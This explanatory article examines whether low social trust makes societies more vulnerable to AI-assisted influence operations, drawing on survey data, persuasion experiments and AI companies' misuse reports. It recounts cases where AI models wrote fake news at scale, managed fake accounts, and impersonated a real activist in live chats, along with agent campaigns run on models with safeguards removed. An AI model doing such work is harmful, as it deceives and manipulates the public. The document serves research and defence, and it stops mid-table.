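# Social trust and vulnerability to AI-run influence operations

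## What social trust, influence operations and vulnerability mean

Social trust is the confidence that members of a society place in one another and in the institutions they share. The share of adults who are ready to trust a stranger ranges from almost none in some countries to most in others. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert attempt to change what a population believes or does, and artificial intelligence can now do much of the work that used to require people. People disagree about whether societies with little trust are easier to harm in this way than societies with plenty, partly because they use the words differently. They use "trust" for at least four attitudes that need not go together, and they call a country "vulnerable" when its citizens see a lot of propaganda, when they believe it, or when believing it harms them.

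### Four kinds of trust

Research on organisations often treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026), which compares Denmark and Romania, takes this definition from a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. In that model, the willingness depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. A patient who trusts a health authority thinks that its staff know which vaccines work, want her to stay well, and would admit a mistake. Propaganda against the authority can target any of these beliefs by calling the staff incompetent, indifferent or corrupt.

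Generalized trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Particularized trust extends only to people one knows or counts as part of one's own group. A shopkeeper who gives credit to cousins and fellow villagers, but never to a customer from the next town, has high particularized trust and little generalized trust. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as parliament, the courts, health authorities and election officials. Media trust is confidence that news outlets report accurately. It can apply to the news in general or to specific outlets, and a person may think poorly of "the news" while relying on the station she watches every evening.

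All four are attitudes, and an attitude can be mistaken. Trustworthiness is whether a person or institution deserves trust, whatever people think of it. If three quarters of a country distrust a parliament whose members take bribes, they have judged it correctly, and a campaign to raise trust would make their judgment worse. Likewise, a viewer who distrusts government-controlled news outlets knows something that a trusting viewer does not. Opinion surveys measure only the attitude, so a low figure may mean that the public is suspicious or that the institution is bad, and nobody can tell which from the figure alone.

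### How surveys measure trust

The standard question on generalized trust comes from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981. Respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful in dealing with people", according to *Most people can be trusted*, an entry in the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute's data catalogue. A country's score is usually the percentage who choose the trusting answer.

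People can be both trusting and cautious, and someone who believes that most people are honest may still lock the car. But the main problem is the phrase "most people". Each respondent decides who that includes, and the group they have in mind differs from country to country. Researchers call the size of this group the radius of trust. Where people deal every day with strangers in shops, offices and trains, "most people" is likely to mean the public at large. Where they deal mainly with relatives and neighbours, it may mean only those people, and a "yes" is then counted as generalized trust when it reflects particularized trust. Two countries with the same score can therefore differ in how their citizens would treat a message from a stranger, which is the situation an influence operation creates. The usual remedy is to ask separately about family, neighbours and people one meets for the first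 time.

Small changes of wording add to the difficulty. Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey across the European Union, has asked its own version of the question at intervals since 1986. GESIS's *Interpersonal Trust*, a page from the German social science archive that keeps the data, lists the variants. For decades the cautious answer was that one "could not be too careful". In 2020 the question became how far respondents trusted the people in their own country. The new wording specifies which people respondents should consider, but the answers can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

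The wording for institutions is simpler. Between 12 March and 5 April 2026, interviewers for the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) read respondents a list of bodies and asked about each, "do you tend to trust it or tend not to trust it?" There is no scale, so "tend not to trust" covers both a voter who doubts a ministry and checks what it publishes and a voter who rejects everything from the ministry unread. If a forged letter incriminated the minister, the first voter would look for confirmation, while the second would believe it on sight.

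### Where trust stands now

*The Media Literacy Index 2026* (Open Society Institute – Sofia, 2026) ranks 41 European societies by their likely resilience to disinformation and includes figures on trust in strangers for most of Europe. The table shows some of these figures alongside the spring 2026 Eurobarometer results, which give the percentage of people who tend to trust each body.

| | Trust in others | Parliament | Legal system | Media | Health staff | Scientists |
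|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 73.9 | 67 | 90 | 62 | 93 | 89 |
| Finland | 68.4 | 57 | 88 | 77 | 92 | 87 |
| Estonia | 33.9 | 29 | 62 | 47 | 77 | 75 |
| Romania | 12.1 | 25 | 45 | 40 | 64 | 58 |
| Greece | 8.4 | 22 | 38 | 14 | 64 | 76 |
| Albania | 2.8 | 29 | 48 | 39 | 65 | 61 |
| EU average | – | 37 | 58 | 43 | 83 | 79 |

The index labels its column on trust in others as a scale from 10 to 0, but that cannot be right for a value of 73.9. The numbers look like percentages of people who chose the trusting answer. The Open Society Institute – Sofia also used imputation to estimate missing values. Belgium, Estonia and Luxembourg all score exactly 33.9, and Ireland and Sweden both score 62.8, so some of these may be estimates taken from another country's data. The differences between Denmark, Estonia and Albania are far too large to be explained by these problems, but small differences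 between countries ranked close together mean little.

"Low-trust country" is a rough label, because people can trust some groups and institutions much more than others. Only 29% of Estonians and 29% of Albanians trust their parliaments, but Estonians are about twelve times as likely as Albanians to trust other people. Only 14% of Greeks tend to trust the media, while 76% tend to trust scientists, which is close to the EU average. A quarter of Romanians trust parliament, and nearly two thirds trust doctors and nurses. People in the same country may therefore be much more willing to believe a health warning than an election result, so a claim that low trust does harm is unclear unless it specifies the kind of trust.

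Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has people rate their trust in others from 0 to 10, and its figures reverse the order in the table. Lucau and colleagues report 2025 averages of 7.5 in Romania and 5.7 in Denmark. They decline to rank the two countries on this measure because the Danish series has a break in 2018 and drops from 8.3 in 2013 to 5.5 in 2018. The break accounts for the Danish figure but not for Romania's, which is well above the EU average of 5.8 even though only about one Romanian in eight picks the trusting answer to the "most people" question. A plausible explanation is that respondents have a different circle of people in mind when asked about "others", though the published averages don't prove it.

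Trust can also change quickly. Egan, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Digital News Report 2026*, surveyed nearly 100,000 people online in 48 markets in January and February 2026 and found that trust in news had dropped significantly in 29 of them. The steepest fall was in the Philippines, where the share of people who trusted most news most of the time went from 38% to 28% in a year, about its 2020 level, according to Chua (2026) in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*. But trust in individual Filipino news brands hardly changed over the same year, and the percentage of people who rated each brand trustworthy was in the high 50s to mid-60s for most of them. Chua connects the fall with political division, attacks on the press and the move to social media, but the survey can't show how much of it, if any, influence operations caused.

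The Philippine figure may even be too high. Egan and colleagues warn that online samples include too few older and poorer people, and only 67% of Filipinos are online. Chua reports that 23% of low-income respondents trusted the news, compared with 43% of high-income respondents.

Political trust can rise just as fast. The Netherlands held a general election in October 2025. The European Commission reports that the share of people there who tend to trust the government rose from 24% that autumn to 49% the following spring. Trust in the Dutch police rose by 3 points over the same months. Trust in the government evidently depends on who governs, and is less stable than trust in the police.

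Countries' rankings on trust are more stable than their levels of trust. In four Eurobarometer waves between spring 2023 and spring 2026, Lucau and colleagues found that between 54% and 65% of Danes trusted their government, compared with 23% to 34% of Romanians, and Denmark led by at least 25 points every time. A researcher can therefore safely call Denmark a high-trust country based on a two-year-old survey. But to measure a particular influence campaign's effect on trust in a government or in the news, she needs measurements from just before and just after it, because an election alone can move the figure by 25 points.

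### Influence operations and automation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) applies the term "influence operation" to any "covert or deceptive" attempt to sway what a chosen audience thinks. Anyone can run one, and the message can be true or false. An agency that leaks a genuine document through an invented whistleblower is running an influence operation. A grandmother who passes on a false rumour in good faith is not, and neither is a ministry that advertises under its own name.

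Besides operations meant to persuade, Goldstein and colleagues describe some meant to activate people who already hold a belief, for instance to bring them out to a protest, and others meant to distract. Distraction is supposed to work because attention on social media is scarce, so a flood of rival stories can bury an awkward one even if they convince nobody. Surveys that ask people whether they believe a claim won't detect such an operation.

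An automated influence operation is one in which AI does much of the writing, image-making, account-running or targeting. There is no agreed threshold for "much". An operation would qualify if a language model, a program that produces text on request, wrote posts in the voices of several hundred invented citizens while other software decided which of them should answer whom. A team of paid commenters who run their posts through a translation program would hardly qualify. Automation of this kind replaces labour, but the operator still has to distribute the text and get people to believe it. Goldstein and colleagues list four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the output, and people whom the output affects.

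Much of the research on trust and belief is about false information in general, often news stories written by people and not spread by covert operators. Its findings therefore apply to automated operations only by inference. They are a reasonable guide to how readers judge a claim they see, but a poor guide to how many claims will reach them.

### Reach, acceptance and consequences

A society's vulnerability is the harm that a given campaign would do to it. Resilience is the opposite, a society's capacity to limit that harm and recover from it. The definition of vulnerability specifies a given campaign because countries face different ones. A state that a hostile neighbour targets every week may suffer more total harm than a state that nobody targets, and still be less vulnerable.

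The harm from an influence operation depends on its reach, acceptance and consequences. Reach is the share of the population that encounters the message. Acceptance is the share of those people who believe it or otherwise respond as the operator hoped. Reach multiplied by acceptance gives the share of the whole population that accepts the message. Consequences are the results of that acceptance, such as votes, missed vaccinations, violence or a lasting loss of confidence in an institution.

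A false claim spreads in two hypothetical countries of ten million people each. In Country A it reaches 1% of the population and 30% of those people accept it, so 30,000 people believe it. In Country B it reaches 5% and 20% of those people accept it, so 100,000 believe it. People who encounter the claim are more likely to accept it in Country A, but Country A has fewer than a third as many believers. If the claim still reached 5% of Country B, acceptance there would have to fall to 6% for the two countries to have the same number of believers.

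The result can reverse again when the consequences of belief are counted. If each believer in Country A did four times as much damage as each believer in Country B, perhaps because they refused a vaccine while those in Country B only complained about the government, Country A would suffer slightly more harm overall. Harm also does not always grow in proportion to the number of believers, since thirty thousand misinformed voters may decide a close election but would not change the outcome of a landslide.

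The multiplication works only if acceptance is measured among the people the message reached. Experiments usually measure it in a sample chosen by the researchers, who show them a false headline. An operator who targets people already inclined to agree will do better than such an experiment suggests, and one whose posts are seen mostly by sceptics will do worse. A typical experiment also doesn't measure reach, which accounted for the whole difference between Country A and Country B.

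Trust may affect reach, acceptance and consequences separately, and not always in the same direction. People who trust established news outlets may spend less time on the sites where an operation runs, which lowers its reach. People who tend to trust strangers could be more likely to accept what a fake persona posts. When a losing candidate claims fraud, election officials whom the public trusts can settle the dispute and limit the consequences. Operations can also affect trust itself. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish the effect of a campaign's content from a later effect that works through trust.

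There are three competing views of how these influences add up. The first is that low trust leaves a society exposed, because people who believe neither officials nor journalists have nobody whose correction they would accept. The second is that distrust can protect a society, because people used to honest dealing may believe a forgery that a more suspicious public would dismiss. The third is that trust is the target, and that influence operations mainly damage people's confidence in one another and in their institutions, whether or not anyone believes a particular false claim.

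## What AI has changed in influence operations

AI has made influence operations much cheaper to staff. One person with a language model can now do work that used to need writers, translators, illustrators and programmers, even in languages they don't speak. Researchers disagree about whether AI has also made the operations more effective, and the evidence is limited. This question matters because a society's level of trust can make a difference only if the messages reach people and influence at least some of them.

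### The stages of an operation

Operators use AI companies' models to plan operations and draft content, so the companies see work that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in the People's Republic of China (PRC). Anthropic chose its cases because they were novel or notable, so they show what operators have managed to do but give little indication of how often. The company also can't follow the material once operators publish it elsewhere.

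An operator first has to choose an audience. In Malaysia, the builders of a commercial election platform used Claude to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They drew on census data, electoral data and millions of voter records, and looked for tension over race, religion and royalty. Anthropic links the platform to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. People connected with the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile, gathered material from over 500 social media channels and grouped individuals inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest record. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, calling this kind of help with planning and targeting "a significant evolution in the threat". Better targeting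 may not make messages more persuasive, though, and neither company compares targeted messages with untargeted ones.

The work AI saves is easiest to see in writing. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Claude often rewrote genuine news reports with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. In Bangladesh, a single operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and aimed them at rural supporters with limited literacy. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to rework Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles for channels that already had readers.

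The ability to work across languages seems to be a large part of AI's appeal for influence operations. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied people who make political content in India and people who defend against propaganda in India and Taiwan. They found that AI made it easier to move between languages and media and to evade detection. Outright deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor the main effect. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risk.

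The people who produce an operation's text now also produce its images and video. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's report ordered comic strips about American electricity prices and cartoons about tariffs, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump and never Xi Jinping. Claude doesn't generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write 1,500 image descriptions, probably for use in another company's model. The operator also turned the stories into audio and video for livestreams. The Iranian exile group made animated speakers who looked like ordinary Iranians and had Persian voices, and hid that they were artificial.

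Running fake accounts used to take a room full of people, but much of the work is now automated. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and gave each a period of harmless activity to make it look genuine. One of the Chinese groups asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and interactions on several platforms.

In the most striking case of replying, also Iranian, the exile group's operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize they were talking to Claude. People who would ignore a stranger's message may answer a friend's, so this technique depends on particularized trust, and distrust of strangers doesn't protect a population against it.

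Finally, operators collect figures on their results, though the figures can be unreliable. The Malaysian platform had dashboards for views and likes, but one request on it was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, so the dashboards partly counted engagement that the platform had faked. In a Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Staff who report to a superior have an incentive to exaggerate, and AI can help them make poor results look good.

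Operators also use AI for office administration. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic, who ran the output of a local radio station, had Claude draft employment contracts that required political loyalty, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. Claude refused the operator's request to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

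### Agents and the forecast of swarms

In these cases people still set the themes and usually supervised the output. A newer kind of operation gives more of the work to agents, programs in which a model uses other software to carry out tasks on its own. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times story from September, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts, coordinated their messages and posted false claims with minimal human involvement. Its sources are American officials, who spoke anonymously, and security researchers. The campaigns were crude, according to the story.

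The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, in most cases with the safeguards switched off. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see how these models are used. OpenAI notes that China's covert programme emphasises Chinese models run locally, and says it doesn't know why the two groups it caught used an American one. The companies' reports may therefore miss the most capable operators.

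Researchers who look further ahead write about AI swarms. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) defines these as persistent groups of coordinated agents that adapt to how a platform responds and disguise an organised campaign as ordinary social life. The Iranian exile operation used live conversation and long-term memory, and the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe used large numbers of self-directed agents. A swarm would combine these features and also learn from the platform's response. No single message would then reveal the campaign, so investigators would have to study its overall pattern.

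Schroeder built a simulated platform to study such campaigns and ran it with up to 100,000 agents. The system records which simulated user saw which message and how far that user's beliefs moved afterwards. Because the researcher configures those beliefs as variables, their movement shows that the simulation works, but not how far real people's beliefs would move. Any evidence it provides that swarms will change opinions is only as strong as its assumptions, though it is useful for practising how to trace a swarm.

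### More output, similar persuasiveness

The best evidence from a real operation comes from DC Weekly, a Russian campaign's website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023, collected before the BBC exposed the site. Until 20 September the site copied stories from a few other outlets almost word for word. After that date it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The operators failed to remove some of the model's notes from the published text, including one that the article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

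Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the change. They can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed plans at the same time.

The articles also covered a wider mix of subjects. The researchers estimated the share *p* of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how many topics a typical article mixes rather than how many the site covers, but other evidence suggests that the site's range widened too. The site began to draw on Fox News and on Russian state media, whose stories the model could translate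 and re-slant. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues compared articles from before and after the switch to AI and found that the AI-assisted ones were still as persuasive. So the operators got more than twice as much text without an obvious loss of quality. Most of that text served to make the site look like a working newspaper, which the campaign used to launder invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one story claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

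An earlier experiment compared AI-written propaganda with propaganda written by people. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent judged the main claims on four of the topics without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two and judged those claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

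| What respondents had read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 article, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 article, two off-topic ones removed | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 article, improved instructions | 46.4% |
| Original human propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 article, improved instructions and best of three | 52.7% |

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these figures are probably a lower bound on how persuasive a current model's articles could be. A bigger reservation is that the researchers showed the article to every participant, while a real campaign can't ensure that people see its material. They also excluded anyone who failed the attention checks or finished in under three minutes. The 19-point gain from an unselected GPT-3 article therefore measures acceptance among attentive readers and doesn't account for reach.

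A chatbot might persuade better than an article because it can answer objections, but the results so far conflict. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested its voice model on over 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races, and that conversations with the model shifted political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did. A week later the remaining effect was 0.8%. In text, the model's articles and chatbots did no better overall than articles by professional writers, but beat them in three comparisons out of twelve. A year later Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 persuaded better than people did, according to the literature review in *When Agents Persuade* (2026). These results don't establish a single figure for how persuasive chatbots are, and models have improved greatly since. Participants in these studies also agreed to talk to the machine,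 whereas a covert operator has to find people who will keep up a conversation with an account they don't know.

None of these experiments gives results by participants' own level of trust. Goldstein and colleagues come closest, finding no sizeable differences by demographic group, party, ideology, news consumption or time on social media, but they don't name trust among the characteristics they checked. They did ask whether the articles seemed trustworthy, and only 38.7% of readers said the original propaganda did, but this doesn't show whether people who distrust parliament or their neighbours were easier to persuade. The similar effects across groups are a slight reason to doubt that trust matters a great deal, at least for attentive Americans reading about unfamiliar foreign topics.

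### Do these operations have any effect?

Sceptics think it may matter little who is most vulnerable, because most of these campaigns barely reach anyone. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns that used AI. Operators had become faster and more productive, but their material was poor. Video presenters' lips didn't match their words, websites published instructions meant for the model, and a Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN left CGTN's logo in the pictures. Organic audiences were small, judging by visible engagement. Graphika had also seen no convincing evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as those the Chinese company GoLaxy claims in leaked documents that it can run. Eleven months later, in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepted that AI can raise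 both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still treated their influence on public opinion as an open question.

The AI companies' own ratings mostly support the sceptics. The companies use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A campaign rated one stays in a single community or on a single platform, and a campaign rated two spreads to several communities on one platform or to one community across several platforms. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains that a six means the campaign has led to a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. The table gives the ratings from Anthropic and, for the Chinese campaigns, from OpenAI.

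| Operation | What the operators made or ran | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| French agency's news sites | 8,913 articles, about 70 sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Iranian exile movement | Impersonation, Instagram networks | 2 |
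| Bangladeshi fake news | 300 false stories, livestreams | 3 |
| Iranian state institutions | Material in six languages | 3 |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on local FM radio | 4 |

In these cases, publishing more did not mean reaching more people. The operators who found an audience mostly used established outlets or recruited real people. The agency with nearly 9,000 articles was rated a two, while an operation that supplied one radio station was rated a four. Anthropic observes that the widest genuine reach came where state media distributed the content. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave a five, higher than for any operation it had disrupted before, to the Russian operation whose operators mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports. That operation worked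 through a fake research institute whose Latin American employees did not know who employed them and seem to have produced most of the original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

When influence operations reach few people, their effects are near zero in every country, so differences in trust can predict almost nothing. Suppose an AI-written article reaches one person in a thousand in a country of ten million, and has the full effect that Goldstein and colleagues measured. It would persuade about 1,900 of its 10,000 readers. If low trust made readers 50% more responsive, it would persuade about 2,900. The difference, about 1,000 people, is 0.01% of the population, which no national survey could detect. If the article reached one person in ten, the same difference in trust would mean nearly 100,000 more people persuaded.

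The known cases may understate the danger, because clumsy campaigns are easier to catch and a good one may never be reported. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could find an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect that intervention. Engagement is also a crude measure. Shadow Play, a pro-Chinese network of YouTube channels in Graphika's sample, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but few comments that looked genuine. The views may have been automated or may have come from people who watched without commenting, and the public figures don't show which.

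One reply to the sceptics is that a few votes can decide a close election, which is presumably why somebody wanted a platform that sorted Malaysian voters by seat. This reply holds only if the people persuaded live where the race is close and change their votes as a result. The experiments measured opinions, not votes, and someone persuaded that sanctions have caused a shortage of medicines in Syria may well vote the same way as before.

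Another reply is that small effects add up. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that operators will exploit this by using AI to reword the same message each time. The rewording would also make it harder for readers and detection systems to notice that the messages came from one source. This is plausible, and experiments that show people a single article can't rule it out. The little evidence on duration suggests that effects fade. The effect of OpenAI's voice conversations had almost vanished after a week, but those participants heard the message only once.

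Persuasion may not be the aim of influence operations. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, two of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study. They tracked 11 false stories about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used in connection with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often posts on X combined it with his name before and after the story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy concerned it. Word counts don't distinguish people who believe a story from people who repeat it to mock it, and the figure doesn't isolate any contribution from AI. But it shows that a campaign can take up a noticeable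 share of a conversation whether or not it changes minds. Linvill adds that politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion and act on it.

Daepp and colleagues heard something similar in Taiwan, where defenders worried less about individual lies than about campaigns that make a view look more common than it is. Operations can also harm particular people. The Chinese operators tried to have ChatGPT insult a dissident, and the Emirati campaign compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. Planted claims can also spread without the operator's help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. If this reply is right, trust may matter less when people first see a false story than when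 they decide whether to believe the officials and journalists who deny it.

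## The view that low trust leaves a society exposed

People who think low trust makes a society easier to harm believe it affects both which stories people see and which denials they accept. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes toward Democracy* (2025) says that trust in institutions that publish reliable information "can act as a shield against disinformation", although trust in the news media mattered little in its own survey of six democracies. Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) developed the view most fully in *Resilience to Online Disinformation* and used it to compare 18 Western democracies. Nearly all of this research concerns false information in general. The claim about AI came later and has much less evidence behind it.

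### How distrust could do harm

The argument starts from the claim that people who distrust the main news outlets look elsewhere for news. Humprecht and colleagues cite research from 2003, before most people got any news from social media, that linked distrust of the news media to greater use of alternative sources. *How to assess national resilience to online disinformation?*, by Balčytienė and Horowitz, gives figures from 2022 that fit this pattern. In Finland, 79% of people tended to trust the press and 11% tended to trust social networks, compared with 37% and 22% in Lithuania. But even in Lithuania more people trusted the press than social networks, so most of the trust that newspapers lack there has not shifted to social networks.

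On this view, these other sources also carry more falsehood. Anyone can post a claim on social media without an editor checking it, and invented stories can earn good money from advertising, as they did for the Macedonian "fake news factories" of the 2016 US election. However, Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022), in *Complicating the Resilience Model*, cite an analysis of American Twitter users in which about 1% of accounts consumed about 80% of the false news. Many people who distrust the main outlets must therefore see very little of it. The main outlets are not always more accurate, either. Dragomir, Rúas-Araújo and Horowitz, in *Beyond online disinformation*, point out that traditional media in many European countries spread disinformation too, often at the government's direction.

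Distrust also weakens corrections. People who have given up on the main outlets are less likely to see those outlets' corrections, and may reject the ones they do see. In Country B from the earlier example, 100,000 people believe a false claim. If the health ministry's correction reaches half of them, and half of those reached trust the ministry and change their minds, 75,000 believers remain. If only a tenth of those reached do, 95,000 remain. The evidence that distrust has this effect is narrower than the claim. Humprecht and colleagues cite studies in which partisans accused fact-checking websites of bias, but a partisan may reject a correction because it hurts her party, even if she trusts institutions in general.

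Finally, people who expect officials to act in bad faith find accusations against them plausible. Suppose that a forged letter appears to show an innocent minister taking a bribe, and that readers think such a letter is three times as likely to turn up if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the minister was corrupt should raise that to 25%, and one who began at 60% should raise it to 82%. Both give the letter the same weight, but the distrustful reader is now fairly sure of something false. His suspicion may still be reasonable. If six in ten of his country's ministers do take bribes, 60% was the right place to start, and the same suspicion will usually help him reach the right conclusion when an accusation is genuine.

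The argument relies on two kinds of trust. People abandon the main outlets because they distrust the media, and they reject a ministry's correction or presume a minister's guilt because they distrust institutions. No step depends directly on whether people trust strangers.

### What AI could add

AI could make this worse by supplying replacements for news outlets that people distrust. A person who has stopped following the national news may still want to know what is going on, and an operator can now cheaply offer her a news site in her own language that focuses on her grievance. The Open Society Institute – Sofia makes a brief version of this claim in its 2026 index, arguing that generative AI first undermines journalists as gatekeepers of information and then helps false information spread.

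Operators can produce the material, as the French agency did for its invented news sites, but it is much less clear that distrustful people will read it. Those sites spread little, and someone who doubts the national broadcaster has no obvious reason to believe a website she has never heard of.

AI may also remove a protection that small countries have had. Humprecht and colleagues argue that producers of false stories prefer large advertising markets because larger audiences bring in more money. For example, if an article costs $50 to write and earns $5 per thousand views, it needs 10,000 views to break even, which is hard to reach in a small language such as Estonian. If a language model cuts the cost to 50 cents, 100 views are enough. This is an inference from their argument, and none of the studies discussed here tested it. It also applies mainly to producers who work for profit, since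 government-funded operators never had to break even.

### The resilience framework

Humprecht and colleagues define resilience mainly as a situation in which disinformation does not reach many citizens. They add that people in a resilient country who do encounter it will be less inclined to support it or pass it on, and sometimes better able to counter it. This definition covers reach and acceptance but not consequences. They drew on earlier research to choose seven national conditions that should affect resilience.

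| Indicator | What goes into it | Expected effect on resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Populist communication | Populist parties' vote share, its change since 2008, leaders' speeches | Lowers |
| Polarisation | Experts' ratings of divisions in society and in online news | Lowers |
| Trust in news | Trust in news overall and in the news people use | Raises |
| Public service broadcasting | Audience share and public funding of public television | Raises |
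| Shared media | Share of people using the most popular news source | Raises |
| Market size | Number of internet users | Lowers |
| Social media news | Use of social media for news, and sharing of news there | Lowers |

Some of these factors work together with trust. A strong public broadcaster, for instance, gives people a common source of facts and pushes its commercial rivals to spend more on their programmes. When most people use the same few outlets, someone who has read a false story is more likely to see the correction.

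Humprecht and colleagues converted each indicator to a standard score so that they could compare indicators with different units. The score is *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *x* is the country's value, *m* is the average across all the countries and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures their spread. They reversed the signs where necessary so that a higher score always meant more resilience. To measure how much two countries differed, they squared the difference between the countries' scores on each of the seven indicators and added up the results. They then grouped the countries using Ward's algorithm, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. They stopped at three groups because any further merger would have put very different countries together, and because three were easy to interpret.

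The largest group consists of Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These countries have relatively high media trust, strong public broadcasters and little polarisation, and the researchers consider them highly resilient. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain form a polarised group with lower trust. The United States is the only country in the third group. Boulianne and colleagues note that it is unclear which group France belongs to.

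The United States stands apart because it has a huge advertising market, weak public service media and a fragmented news audience, as well as low trust, high polarisation and a lot of populist rhetoric. Market size may account for much of this. If the other 17 countries' advertising markets were all equally small, the American market would lie 4.2 standard deviations from theirs, which would add 18 to the squared distance. Two countries that differ by one standard deviation on all seven indicators have a squared distance of only 7. So the United States would probably still have stood apart even if Americans trusted their news as much as Finns do. Humprecht and colleagues acknowledge that they included only one large market and recommend adding others. Boulianne and colleagues surveyed four countries and suggest that the real exception is the United Kingdom, for its high resilience.

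### The Media Literacy Index

The Open Society Institute – Sofia, a Bulgarian foundation, has published its Media Literacy Index since 2017 and describes it as a measure of "predictors of media literacy". Education makes up 45% of a country's score, and two thirds of that comes from pupils' reading results in PISA, the OECD's international school tests. Media freedom, as rated by Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders, makes up 40%. Trust in others counts for 10% and online political participation for 5%. The institute converts each set of figures to a scale from 0 to 100 and takes the weighted average.

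The institute justifies including trust by pointing to people's extreme mistrust of institutions, mainstream media, politicians and experts. But its formula uses generalized trust, which the institute calls a "related indicator" and treats as a sign of a successful society. As a result, Estonia gets 5.2 points for trust and Albania 1.9, even though Estonians and Albanians trust their parliaments equally.

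The annex to the index gives the converted figures for each country, so anyone can work out where a country's points come from. The table shows this breakdown for six countries.

| | Trust in others (%) | Points from media freedom | Points from education | Points from trust | Points from participation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 73.9 | 29.2 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 71 |
| Estonia | 33.9 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 69 |
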